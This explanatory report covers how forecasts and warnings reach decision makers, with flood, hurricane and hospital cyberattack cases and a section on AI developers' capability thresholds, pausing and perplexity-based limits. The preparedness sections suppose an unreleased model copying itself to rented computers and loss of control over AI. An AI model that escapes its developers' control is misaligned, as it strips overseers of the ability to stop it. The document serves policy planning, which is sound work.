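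Producing a number is harder than reading one. Friedman and colleagues also asked participants to estimate probabilities, and those who had to use percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor forecasters. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. In this larger sample, overconfidence was much the same in words and numbers, and two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

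These quick survey answers do not show how accurate a carefully prepared forecast would be, but they suggest that an adviser should not guess what percentage a forecaster means by "likely". If the official needs a number, the adviser should ask the forecaster for it.

A number is the best format when the forecaster has a record to support it and the official has a threshold to compare it with. It may also protect the forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when an event with a low forecast probability happened anyway, people thought better of forecasters who had used numbers than of those who had used words, but the reverse was true when the event did not happen.

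### Ranges

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how policymakers use a range. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, they asked 217 policymakers how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C by 2100, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C. They then showed each person the main climate models' predictions for one emissions path and asked again, this time assuming that path.

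Each person saw one of three charts. All three had a box containing the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. One had only the box and line, another added a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, and 18% changed none of their answers. Overall, their second answers were closer to their own first ones than to the models' probabilities. The chart with all the dots moved people furthest towards the models in all four temperature bands except warming above 4°C. The policymakers thought all three charts equally credible, so asking them which one they believed would not have revealed the difference.

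The researchers repeated the test with 140 business students who had trained for a mock climate negotiation. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' and moved closer to the models' forecasts, but the type of chart made no difference. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers, and negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. A forecaster who tries out a chart on colleagues or students could therefore wrongly conclude that its design doesn't matter to policymakers.

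When experts disagree about an AI forecast, there is reason to show every estimate rather than only the lowest and highest. If ten experts give 1–3% and one gives 30%, "1% to 30%" hides that ten of the eleven estimates are 3% or lower, which a plot with one dot per expert shows immediately. But the dots are people's estimates, not results from climate models that researchers have compared with past temperatures. Experts who work together and read the same papers also don't provide eleven independent pieces of evidence, so the forecaster should say who they are.

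A range can also slant a message. In the US experiment by Thaler and colleagues, some senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point interval, such as "between 15 and 25 percent". Senders who wanted to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely than honest ones to pick the interval. A wide range with no explanation of its ends deserves the same suspicion as a vague word like "substantial". When a range accompanies a word such as "likely", it should be narrower than the word's standard range if the evidence allows. In recommendations to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) gives the example of narrowing the default range for "likely" from 60–85% to 65–75%.

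Graphs of ranges suit some readers much better than others. The residents the Environment Agency consulted unanimously rejected a chart with shaded bands around the forecast river flow, and one took it to mean "between a lot and nothing", but some of the emergency responders liked that chart best. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, an international survey and interview study, found that people who received epidemic forecasts preferred graphs and short policy briefs to single estimates or statistical intervals, which they often found hard to interpret. As the Paris experiment showed, people don't always best understand the format they prefer, but preference still matters because a chart only helps people who read it.

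### A best estimate and a reasonable worst case

Since the winter floods of 2013–14, the Environment Agency's river forecasters have described two scenarios instead of giving a probability. According to Arnal and colleagues, officers use the "best estimate", based on the middle of the range of forecast rainfall and river conditions, to plan where and when to issue flood warnings. They use the "reasonable worst case", based on the upper part of the range, to prepare and to tell other organisations what could happen.

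This division makes sense because preparing unnecessarily usually does much less harm than warning the public unnecessarily. Unlike a percentage, a scenario also shows an official what a bad outcome would involve.

Scenarios don't show how likely an outcome is. For Monday's forecast, the best estimate would be a dry town and the reasonable worst case would be a flood. Those two descriptions would fit a 5% or a 40% chance of flooding almost equally well, so the officer can't compare them with the 10% threshold for sending barriers.

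The winter floods of 2019–20 exposed another weakness. In March 2020, Neil Ryan, a lead forecasting officer at the agency's Leeds centre, told Arnal and colleagues that small differences in rainfall within and between river catchments had greatly affected the rivers. Two weather scenarios could not capture those differences, and melting snow was a particular problem. He thought that running the whole weather ensemble through the river models would have helped forecasters understand the risk better and explain it more clearly to responders. Two scenarios fall short partly because the worst storm track for one valley may miss the next, so no single scenario is the worst for a whole region.

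Scenarios are attractive for AI because they don't require a probability that nobody can support. An official can ask how a hospital would cope with three weeks without electronic records before anyone agrees how likely that is. But a "reasonable worst case" is harder to justify for AI than for floods, because flood forecasters take theirs from the upper part of a calculated range, while an AI forecaster has to choose one by judgement. A hospital can do nothing with a scenario of human extinction, so the forecaster should pick the worst outcome that the recipient could still prepare for, and give at least a rough idea of how unlikely it is.

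### A grid of likelihood and impact

In the daily Flood Guidance Statement, forecasters rate the likelihood of flooding from very low to high and its impact from minimal to severe. Each pair of ratings corresponds to a green, yellow, amber or red box on a grid.

Emergency responders already weigh likelihood against impact. At workshops run by Kashefi and colleagues, they explained that a very likely event with little impact may need no response, while an unlikely event with a high impact may need one. The grid also lets a national official watching 50 counties find the worst ones quickly.

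The colour loses information, though, because a likely minor flood and an unlikely severe one can both be yellow. A council needs to clear some drains for the minor flood and to find out who could run an evacuation for the severe one. Forecasters therefore need to say which box they mean.

People also interpret colours in their own way. Older residents in the focus groups said they would act on the colour, whatever the percentage next to it. Another resident saw no red on a map shaded by the chance of flooding and asked whether that meant the area wasn't flooding, although a key explained the shades.

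A grid like this is too coarse at low probabilities for AI catastrophes. With four likelihood steps, a 0.1% chance and a 10% chance of the same disaster would probably share a box, and the official would see the same colour for risks that differ a hundredfold. Steps at 0.1%, 1% and 10% would help if forecasters could tell those levels apart. Otherwise a grid is more useful for comparing incidents that happen fairly often, such as AI-assisted fraud and attacks on public services.

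### Conditional forecasts

None of these formats tells an official what difference acting would make. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else happens, and the most useful kind for an official gives two chances: one if the official acts and one if not. If the chance is p₀ without the action and p₁ with it, an action that costs C is worthwhile when

C < (p₀ − p₁)L

where L is the loss if the event happens. This is the earlier cost-loss rule in another form, because the share of the loss that the action prevents, e, is (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. The bank in the earlier example had to guess that early patching would avoid 60% of the loss. Somebody who studies how attackers work could have estimated it better.

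Forecasters need to word conditional forecasts carefully. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance of a major attack on hospitals if the government passes emergency rules on AI, and 4% if it doesn't. The panel may have given the higher figure because governments tend to pass emergency rules when they have seen something alarming, so the gap doesn't show that the rules cause attacks. To find the effect of the rules, forecasters should estimate what would happen if the government passed them tomorrow, knowing only what it knows today.

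The official may also not accept the condition attached to a forecast. In the Paris experiment, Bosetti and colleagues could not rule out that policymakers' answers reflected their own doubts about whether emissions would follow the path in the question. A minister who hears that the risk falls to 3% "if hospitals separate their backups" may privately assume that half the hospitals never will. It's better to ask about that doubt openly and forecast separately whether the condition will be met.

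Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the two futures happens. A forecaster who gives them to many hospitals can compare those that acted with those that didn't, but the hospitals that acted may already have been better run. A forecaster can't make this comparison for a single national decision.

### One warning in four formats

Suppose a security agency sends this to the chief executive of a hospital network: "Advanced AI models could pose a serious threat to hospital systems. Organisations should remain vigilant." She can't tell from it how large the threat is, when it might come or what to do.

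She could spend £600,000 on separating the backups from the main network, but she must order the work by 30 April. An attack that took patient records offline for more than a day would cost about £15m. These figures are illustrative. The forecast covers any such cyberattack, because investigators may never establish whether the attackers used AI.

| Format | The rewritten warning | What she can do with it |
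|---|---|---|
| Number | The chance of such an attack in the next 12 months is about 8%. Before the new model's release it was about 5%. | Compare the risk with others and see that it has risen |
| Range | Our forecasters' estimates run from 3% to 15%, and most are between 6% and 10%. | Check whether the decision depends on who is right |
| Scenarios | Best estimate: more attempts, and a few hours' disruption. Reasonable worst case: three weeks without records. | Test whether wards could work on paper for three weeks |
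| Conditional forecast | The chance is about 8% if you leave the backups as they are, and about 3% if you separate them by 30 April. | Decide whether the work is worth its cost |

With the number, she can work out an expected loss of £1.2m, so the £600,000 is worth spending if it prevents at least half of that loss. She still doesn't know whether it would. The range rightly makes the decision look harder. At 3% the expected loss is only £450,000, so even perfect protection would not repay the cost. At 15% the work would have to prevent only about a quarter of the expected loss.

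The scenarios aren't enough for her to decide whether to buy the separate backups, but they may be the most useful format for the head of nursing, who has to find out how long the paper forms would last.

The conditional forecast comes closest to settling whether to buy the work. Cutting the chance from 8% to 3% avoids £750,000 of expected loss, £150,000 more than the work costs. But the experts still disagree about the chance without the work. If the work removes the same share of the risk whatever the starting level, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 6.4%, and some forecasters put it lower.

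A single message can combine a probability, a range and a scenario: "We estimate about an 8% chance that a cyberattack will take your patient records offline for more than a day in the next 12 months, up from 5% before the new model's release. Our estimates run from 3% to 15%. Separating your backups by 30 April would cut the 8% to about 3%. If an attack succeeds, we recommend planning for up to three weeks without records."

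## Agree in advance what each threshold will set off

The hospital chief executive who receives an 8% forecast can work out that separating her backups is worthwhile at any probability above 6.4%. To place the order by the 30 April deadline, she still has to persuade a board that wants a second estimate and a finance director who would rather wait for the new budget. If they had all agreed in January to place the order as soon as the security agency's figure passed 6.4%, she could have ordered without further debate. A threshold with an action agreed in advance is called a trigger. Humanitarian agencies have used triggers for about a decade to release money before a flood arrives.

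### Forecast-based financing

Relief money usually arrives after a disaster, because donors respond to damage they can see. Under forecast-based financing, the Red Cross and several UN agencies agree beforehand on a probability threshold, a list of actions and a budget, and release the money when a forecast passes the threshold. The Red Cross tried this in Uganda and a few other countries in the mid-2010s. In 2018 its international federation, the IFRC, opened a fund for it.

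A national Red Cross society that wants to use the fund writes an early action protocol, usually with the country's weather and flood services. The protocol names the forecast, the level that triggers action, the actions, the people who will carry them out and the cost. The IFRC reviews it and can approve it for up to five years. People argue over these choices while the protocol is being written and reviewed, so once a forecast passes the level, nobody has to write an appeal or convince a donor that the flood is coming.

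To choose the level, staff use past floods to find the river height at which serious damage began. They pick actions they can finish in the time the forecast allows. Then they compare old forecasts with what the river did, to see how often each possible level would have set off the actions and how often a flood would have followed. The cost-loss rule gives a minimum, but a fund with a fixed budget may need a higher level so that the money lasts. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016), who describe the Uganda pilot in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, also consider how long an action stays useful. Water purification tablets still help if the flood comes a week late, so that should not count as a false alarm.

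The agencies call it "acting in vain" when they respond and no disaster follows, and they accept in advance that this will sometimes happen. If the threshold is 50% and the forecasts are well calibrated, up to half of the responses may be in vain. An auditor who later finds one can look up the share that the funder agreed to. Agencies also favour actions that do some good even if no disaster follows, such as giving cash to poor households.

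The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund used a trigger of this kind for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. The agencies would go on standby if GloFAS, a worldwide counterpart of the European flood system EFAS, forecast about ten days ahead a more than 50% chance that the river would reach a flow seen about once in five years. The fund would release money only if Bangladesh's own flood centre then forecast, five days ahead, that the river would pass a set height above its danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July, and the fund released $5.2 million to three UN agencies. One of them, the World Food Programme, sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households.

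*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received these payments with similar ones that did not, using a phone survey about three months later. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They also lost fewer assets and borrowed less on costly terms. The payments were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was also with no payment, not with the same payment after the flood. The study is therefore better evidence that $53 helps in a flood than that paying it early helps more.

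Nobody in the Bangladesh scheme had much reason to dispute the reading. The threshold was a water level at a river gauge, and separate bodies made the forecast, funded the payments and delivered the cash.

### A trigger that officials did not follow at once

Lee County, on Florida's Gulf coast, had an emergency plan that specified when to evacuate, but it still waited to order an evacuation before Hurricane Ian in September 2022, according to a New York Times reconstruction published a few days after the storm. The plan was to evacuate the lowest-lying zone if there was a 10% chance of a storm surge more than six feet above ground, or a 60% chance of three feet. By the night of Sunday 25 September, forecasts gave parts of the county a 10–40% chance of more than six feet.

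Several counties further up the coast ordered evacuations on Monday. Lee County's officials discussed one that day but decided to wait overnight to see how the forecast changed. They issued the first order on Tuesday morning, a little over 30 hours before Ian came ashore on Wednesday afternoon. The sea rose more than ten feet above ground at Fort Myers Beach, and dozens of people in the county died.

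Officials defended the delay by pointing out that forecasts showed the storm heading further north, towards Tampa. The most likely track did lie there on Sunday, but the plan's trigger was based on surge, which can be deadly far from the storm's centre. The surge forecast had already passed the trigger level. It is less clear how many people an earlier order would have saved, because many residents stayed after the order came.

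The Bangladesh money was released without a fresh decision, but Lee County's plan still needed somebody to order the evacuation, so officials could treat 10% as the point at which to start discussing it. A 10% threshold is also much harder to follow than a 50% one. An official who evacuates people every time the chance is 10% will look wrong afterwards about nine times in ten, and few would do that unless their superiors had accepted it beforehand.

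### Capability thresholds and "cannot rule out"

AI developers' capability thresholds have the same parts as these plans, but the indicator is what a model can do rather than the chance of an event. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023 in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's original policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development and release.

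One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company responded as a model came close to it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next top model whether or not tests showed it needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before.

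Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model in May 2025 with the stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor each conversation and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened controls on the model's weights, for example by requiring two people to authorise access.

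"Cannot rule out" is a different trigger from "has crossed" because it reverses the burden of proof. It responds to what Lohn calls plausibility, so it takes effect early and doesn't require experts to agree on a probability, but it also applies to anything that nobody has tested properly. It therefore suits actions that are easy to undo and do little harm if they prove unnecessary. Anthropic's safeguards met both conditions. The classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests, and the company kept the option of turning them off if later evidence showed that the model was below the threshold.

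It would work much less well for a pause in development. A company that had to stop whenever it could not rule out a danger might never restart, since some dangers are very hard to rule out. Unlike the parties in Bangladesh, the company also runs most of the tests, judges whether they rule out the danger, and bears the cost of pausing if they do not.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

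By early 2026 this uncertainty had become normal. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

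A second threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that was clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. This was sensible because people can agree much more easily on whether one model is clearly better than another than on whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and writing a report is a manageable amount of work even if the model turns out to be harmless.

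Two weeks later the company dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. Anthropic said that ambiguous results made a weak public case for industry-wide action, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company could not meet some of the highest requirements alone. It also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace.

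Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the company committed to its existing safeguards against weapons misuse, but turns many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. The company still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

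- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

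Both conditions depend on what rivals are doing in private, and the company acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold. This makes them weak triggers, whether or not the argument about competitors is sound. The policy has firmer rules on approval. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report, and if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it too.

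Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a critical risk report will not draw the attention that breaking a public promise to pause would have. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would bring huge costs or a pause.

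### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an indicator that doesn't require anybody to judge how dangerous a model is. Language models begin their training by learning to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. Perplexity measures how well they do it. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position i, then over N pieces

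perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives the right continuation a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and people use the two terms almost interchangeably.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes a proposal under which developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. About a week later, OpenAI, which had twice paused some of its training that year, widened the idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence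 becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a number that a developer can measure without a long laboratory trial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, it is far removed from tests that somebody could act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

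Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He added that developers could game a limit on loss, and that it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

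Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, illustrate the gaming problem with a model that never uses the letter Z. A developer could surely make such a model extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a larger scheme.

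Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anybody can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into everything else.

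Anthropic slowed down without a published trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

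Some reports confused this delay with another. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and the essay describe them as a delay to training. The essay also mentions a separate pause in releasing new frontier models until the company improves the classifiers that catch misuse. An official who heard only "six-week release delay" would be mistaken about both the event and its date.

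Amodei said that the training delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This gives the delay an action and a review date, but the passage doesn't define "satisfied" in measurable terms, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has kept to its standard or relaxed it.

### Firm triggers and their critics

The best evidence for firm triggers in AI comes from Anthropic's experience while it had them. The company says that having to comply with its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which were ready in May 2025. Firm triggers also let people argue about the response before anyone knows who will lose by it. If a developer pauses because of one, other companies and governments have more reason to believe the danger is serious.

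*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites games in which players can pay to avoid a shared disaster, and reports that cooperation collapses when the location or consequences of the threshold are uncertain. A well-known experiment of this type, reported by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), supports only the claim about location. Players who knew how much the group had to contribute usually contributed enough. Players who knew only a range mostly failed, because each could hope that the group was already safe or fear that disaster would happen anyway. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

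These games were played for small sums, but the finding fits the AI case uncomfortably well. Experts disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and about how capable a model must be to cause one, and the second disagreement is what broke cooperation in the games.

Developers don't have to wait until somebody finds the true threshold. A trigger needs a line that everybody can read, but that line doesn't have to be the exact point where the danger begins. The Jamuna, for example, does not become dangerous at precisely the flow it reaches once in five years. This is the strongest argument for perplexity, which gives a clear line in a roughly sensible place. It also makes the objection about gaming more important, because developers, unlike rivers, can see a clear line and find ways around it.

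Unexpected risks are harder to deal with. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and began requiring a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. This catches more risks, but it brings back the judgement that a trigger was meant to remove. False alarms also damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, as Mengesha points out.

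A reasonable compromise is to make small actions automatic and to require a decision by a deadline for large ones. Telling a regulator, running an outside test or switching on classifiers can happen without further discussion once the number crosses the threshold. For a pause, the trigger should require a named person to decide within a fixed number of days and publish the reasons. Somebody should also be able to order the same actions when no trigger has fired, much as Dale and Wicks let a duty officer overrule the calculation and record why. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when its policy does not require it, but that does not oblige anyone to decide whether to pause, so a duty to decide is still needed.

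It would also help if whoever reads the indicator did not pay for the action. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that new legislation could empower a federal centre to determine when a pause is warranted. That would be closer to the arrangement in Bangladesh.

### A registry of plans, and planning by capacity

Even a good trigger commits only the organizations that agreed to it. If a developer finds that a model has copied itself to rented computers, the cloud company, the police and the government may each have no plan for responding. To prevent this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would name the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The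 authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps, and use what it learned from drills and real incidents to update the library.

Filing a plan is easy and so is ignoring it, so the proposal includes incentives. Good plans might earn easier regulation or access to public computing power. Those filing might also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond is the most interesting part because it would penalise the owner for not acting, whereas the owner in Lee County mainly faced the consequences of acting. It is also the part companies are most likely to resist, since Mengesha expects them to value ambiguity when they bargain with regulators and competitors. The registry is only a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether such filings change behaviour.

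Governments can also prepare without agreeing on any threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), starts from what a government would have to be able to do. Without estimating a probability, officials can ask who would detect it today if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. The paper notes that a plan built around the most likely threat can fail badly. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and preparations for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

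The method has three steps.

1. Planners collect scenarios systematically. Within each class of threat, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, they choose three yes-or-no features, for instance whether somebody intended the harm, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This guards against a list full of similar cases. In a US planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism.
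2. They rate each government capacity against each scenario. Does it apply, could the government use it in time, is there a substitute, how effective is it and what harm might it do to others?
3. They choose a rule, such as "helps in many scenarios and rarely backfires" or "matters in the worst cases", and see which capacities come out on top.

In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 capacities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. Restricting a model's deployment was needed in fewer scenarios but was more often decisive. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capacities, none of which had a substitute, so the response would fail if any one were missing. The researchers treat these results as tentative, as they should with so few ratings. But if more experts reached the same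 ranking, a government could start on the top-ranked capacities before anyone had agreed how likely an AI crisis is.

Capacity planning shows what a government must be able to do, and a trigger complements it by setting when the government will start. Lee County had the roads, shelters and zones it needed for an evacuation, but it lost a day deciding whether to order one.

### A template for a trigger

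Forecasters and decision makers should agree on each threshold and the response it will trigger before there is a forecast to argue about. The person who will be held accountable if the response proves unnecessary should sign the agreement.

The indicator needs wording that two people would read the same way. Anthropic had to clarify its "two years into one" threshold within six weeks, because some readers thought it might refer to researchers' productivity instead of the progress of AI. The level should come with the number of times the signatories expect to act in vain. For an expensive action, the level can have two stages, as in Bangladesh. The owner needs a deputy, and needs the authority and money in advance. The expiry date forces a review, which matters more for AI than for rivers, because a test that was informative for one model may be uninformative for the next.

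The table fills in the template for the hospital network and for a hypothetical AI developer.

| Field | Hospital network | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The security agency's monthly estimate of the chance that a cyberattack takes patient records offline for more than a day in the next 12 months | An outside evaluator's test of whether a new model helps novices plan a biological weapon, compared with a search engine |
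| Level | 6.4% or more in any one estimate. At exactly that level, about 15 such years in 16 would pass without an attack even if nobody acted | The evaluator cannot rule out meaningful help. Signatories accept that the model may later prove harmless |
| Action | Sign the £600,000 contract to separate the backups | Release the model only with classifiers switched on, and tell the regulator within two days |
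| Owner | The head of IT, with the money already approved; the deputy if absent | A named safety officer who does not report to the head of product; the deputy if absent |
| Expiry | 30 April, the last date for ordering | Six months after signing, or when testing starts on a more capable model, if that is sooner |

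## Build the working relationship that carries a warning into action

The hospital network's trigger will fail if the security agency emails its monthly estimate to someone who no longer works there. It will also fail if the estimate covers attacks on hospitals in general, because staff won't know whether the chance of an attack on their own network exceeds 6.4%. Failures like these contributed to two of Europe's deadliest floods this century. Forecasters warned of dangerous rain well before the water came, but the messages telling people how to protect themselves came too late for many of them.

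### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On the night of 14 July 2021 the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine, flooded more than 60 kilometres of its valley and killed 135 people. Detectives questioned more than 300 witnesses and analysed 11,000 emergency calls. Rhineland-Palatinate's justice ministry reported the prosecutors' conclusions to the state parliament (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024).

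The first sign had come four days earlier, on 10 July, when EFAS gave a 22% chance of a one-in-twenty-year flood in the Rhine basin, according to the hydrologist Hannah Cloke, cited by the Belgian broadcaster BRF. She thought this figure, though uncertain, should have led national authorities to look more closely. A flood that size has only about a 0.14% chance of hitting any single stretch of river in a given ten days, so 22% was a strong signal, although it was far below the thresholds that services use for public warnings.

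In *Europe floods*, written within a week of the 2021 floods, Cloke (2021) counts around 25 warnings from the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) for particular parts of the Rhine and Meuse basins. The German weather service separately forecast more than 200 mm of rain. Cloke found that the floods closely matched the forecasts, but concluded that the warning system as a whole had failed. She does research with the EFAS team but does not work for the part that issues forecasts.

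The EFAS forecasts did not go directly to the Ahr district. According to the federal government's answer to a question in the Bundestag, Germany's regular EFAS members were the flood centres of several states, including Rhineland-Palatinate, where the Ahr lies. The federal civil protection office saw EFAS information only in a daily EU crisis report. That report first mentioned a developing danger in neighbouring North Rhine-Westphalia on 14 July, and did not mention Rhineland-Palatinate. The Ahr's basin covers only about 900 square kilometres, which is too small for a formal EFAS notification even under today's rules.

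The district received weather warnings starting on 12 July, and towns began taking precautions the next day. Most of the times below come from the prosecutors' account.

| Time on 14 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:34 | The district's volunteer disaster inspector sends a phone alert about local flooding, advising people to avoid cellars and riverbanks |
| 15:24 | Pagers call out the district's incident command. It has no rota, so chance decides who comes |
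| 17:17 | The state environment agency puts the Ahr on its highest warning level |
| 17:40 | The incident command meets, led by the volunteer inspector |
| 19:00–20:00 | The elected district head visits the command and then leaves |
| 19:35 | A second phone alert tells people to avoid ground-floor flats |
| About 21:00 | The command recognises the danger to towns on the lower Ahr |
| About 22:00 | The command declares the highest alarm level |
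| 23:09 | The district recommends evacuating homes within 50 metres of the river |
| About 02:00 | The flood wave reaches a home for disabled people in Sinzig, where twelve residents die |

The river forecast was partly at fault. In mid-afternoon the state environment agency expected the gauge at Altenahr to reach a little over 5 metres, far above the previous record of 3.71. The agency lowered the forecast to around 4 metres at about half past six, then raised it to nearly 7 after eight. Later reconstructions put the peak at about 10. Prosecutors concluded that no forecast had predicted such a fast and complex flood, so officials had no duty to evacuate the whole valley that morning. Their conclusion is compatible with Cloke's verdict, which was about forecasts for a large region rather than what officials could know about one narrow valley. But an official who knew of the 5-metre forecast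 had good reason to warn people near the river before dark.

Communication was worse. Most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz, and no office combined them with reports from the valley. Fire crews had no time to report what they saw and could not hear the radio traffic of neighbouring municipalities. Mobile reception in the command's rooms was very poor. As a result, the command probably never had an accurate picture of the flood.

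The district also took too long to decide. The district head was legally responsible for the whole response, but he had not set up an administrative staff to run it and was in the command room for only about an hour. People had to reach him and others by phone or email to agree on warnings, and more than an hour passed between the highest alarm and the evacuation advice. Prosecutors found that he should have stayed, but that his presence would probably not have changed the decisions, because he lacked expertise and would have followed the command's advice.

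Even a clear instruction might not have saved everyone. An order to evacuate the area around the Sinzig home went out between 23:30 and midnight, which should have left at least two hours, but firefighters arrived at about the same time as the wave. Elsewhere, many of those who died had refused to leave or had gone back for their belongings.

### What the courts have decided about the Ahr

Prosecutors closed the criminal case in April 2024. Under German law, failing to act counts as the cause of a death only if acting would have prevented it with a probability bordering on certainty. Hardly any early warning could meet that standard, because a warning only makes deaths less likely. Fear of blame already gives officials a reason to wait, and under this rule they have little reason to fear prosecution for waiting.

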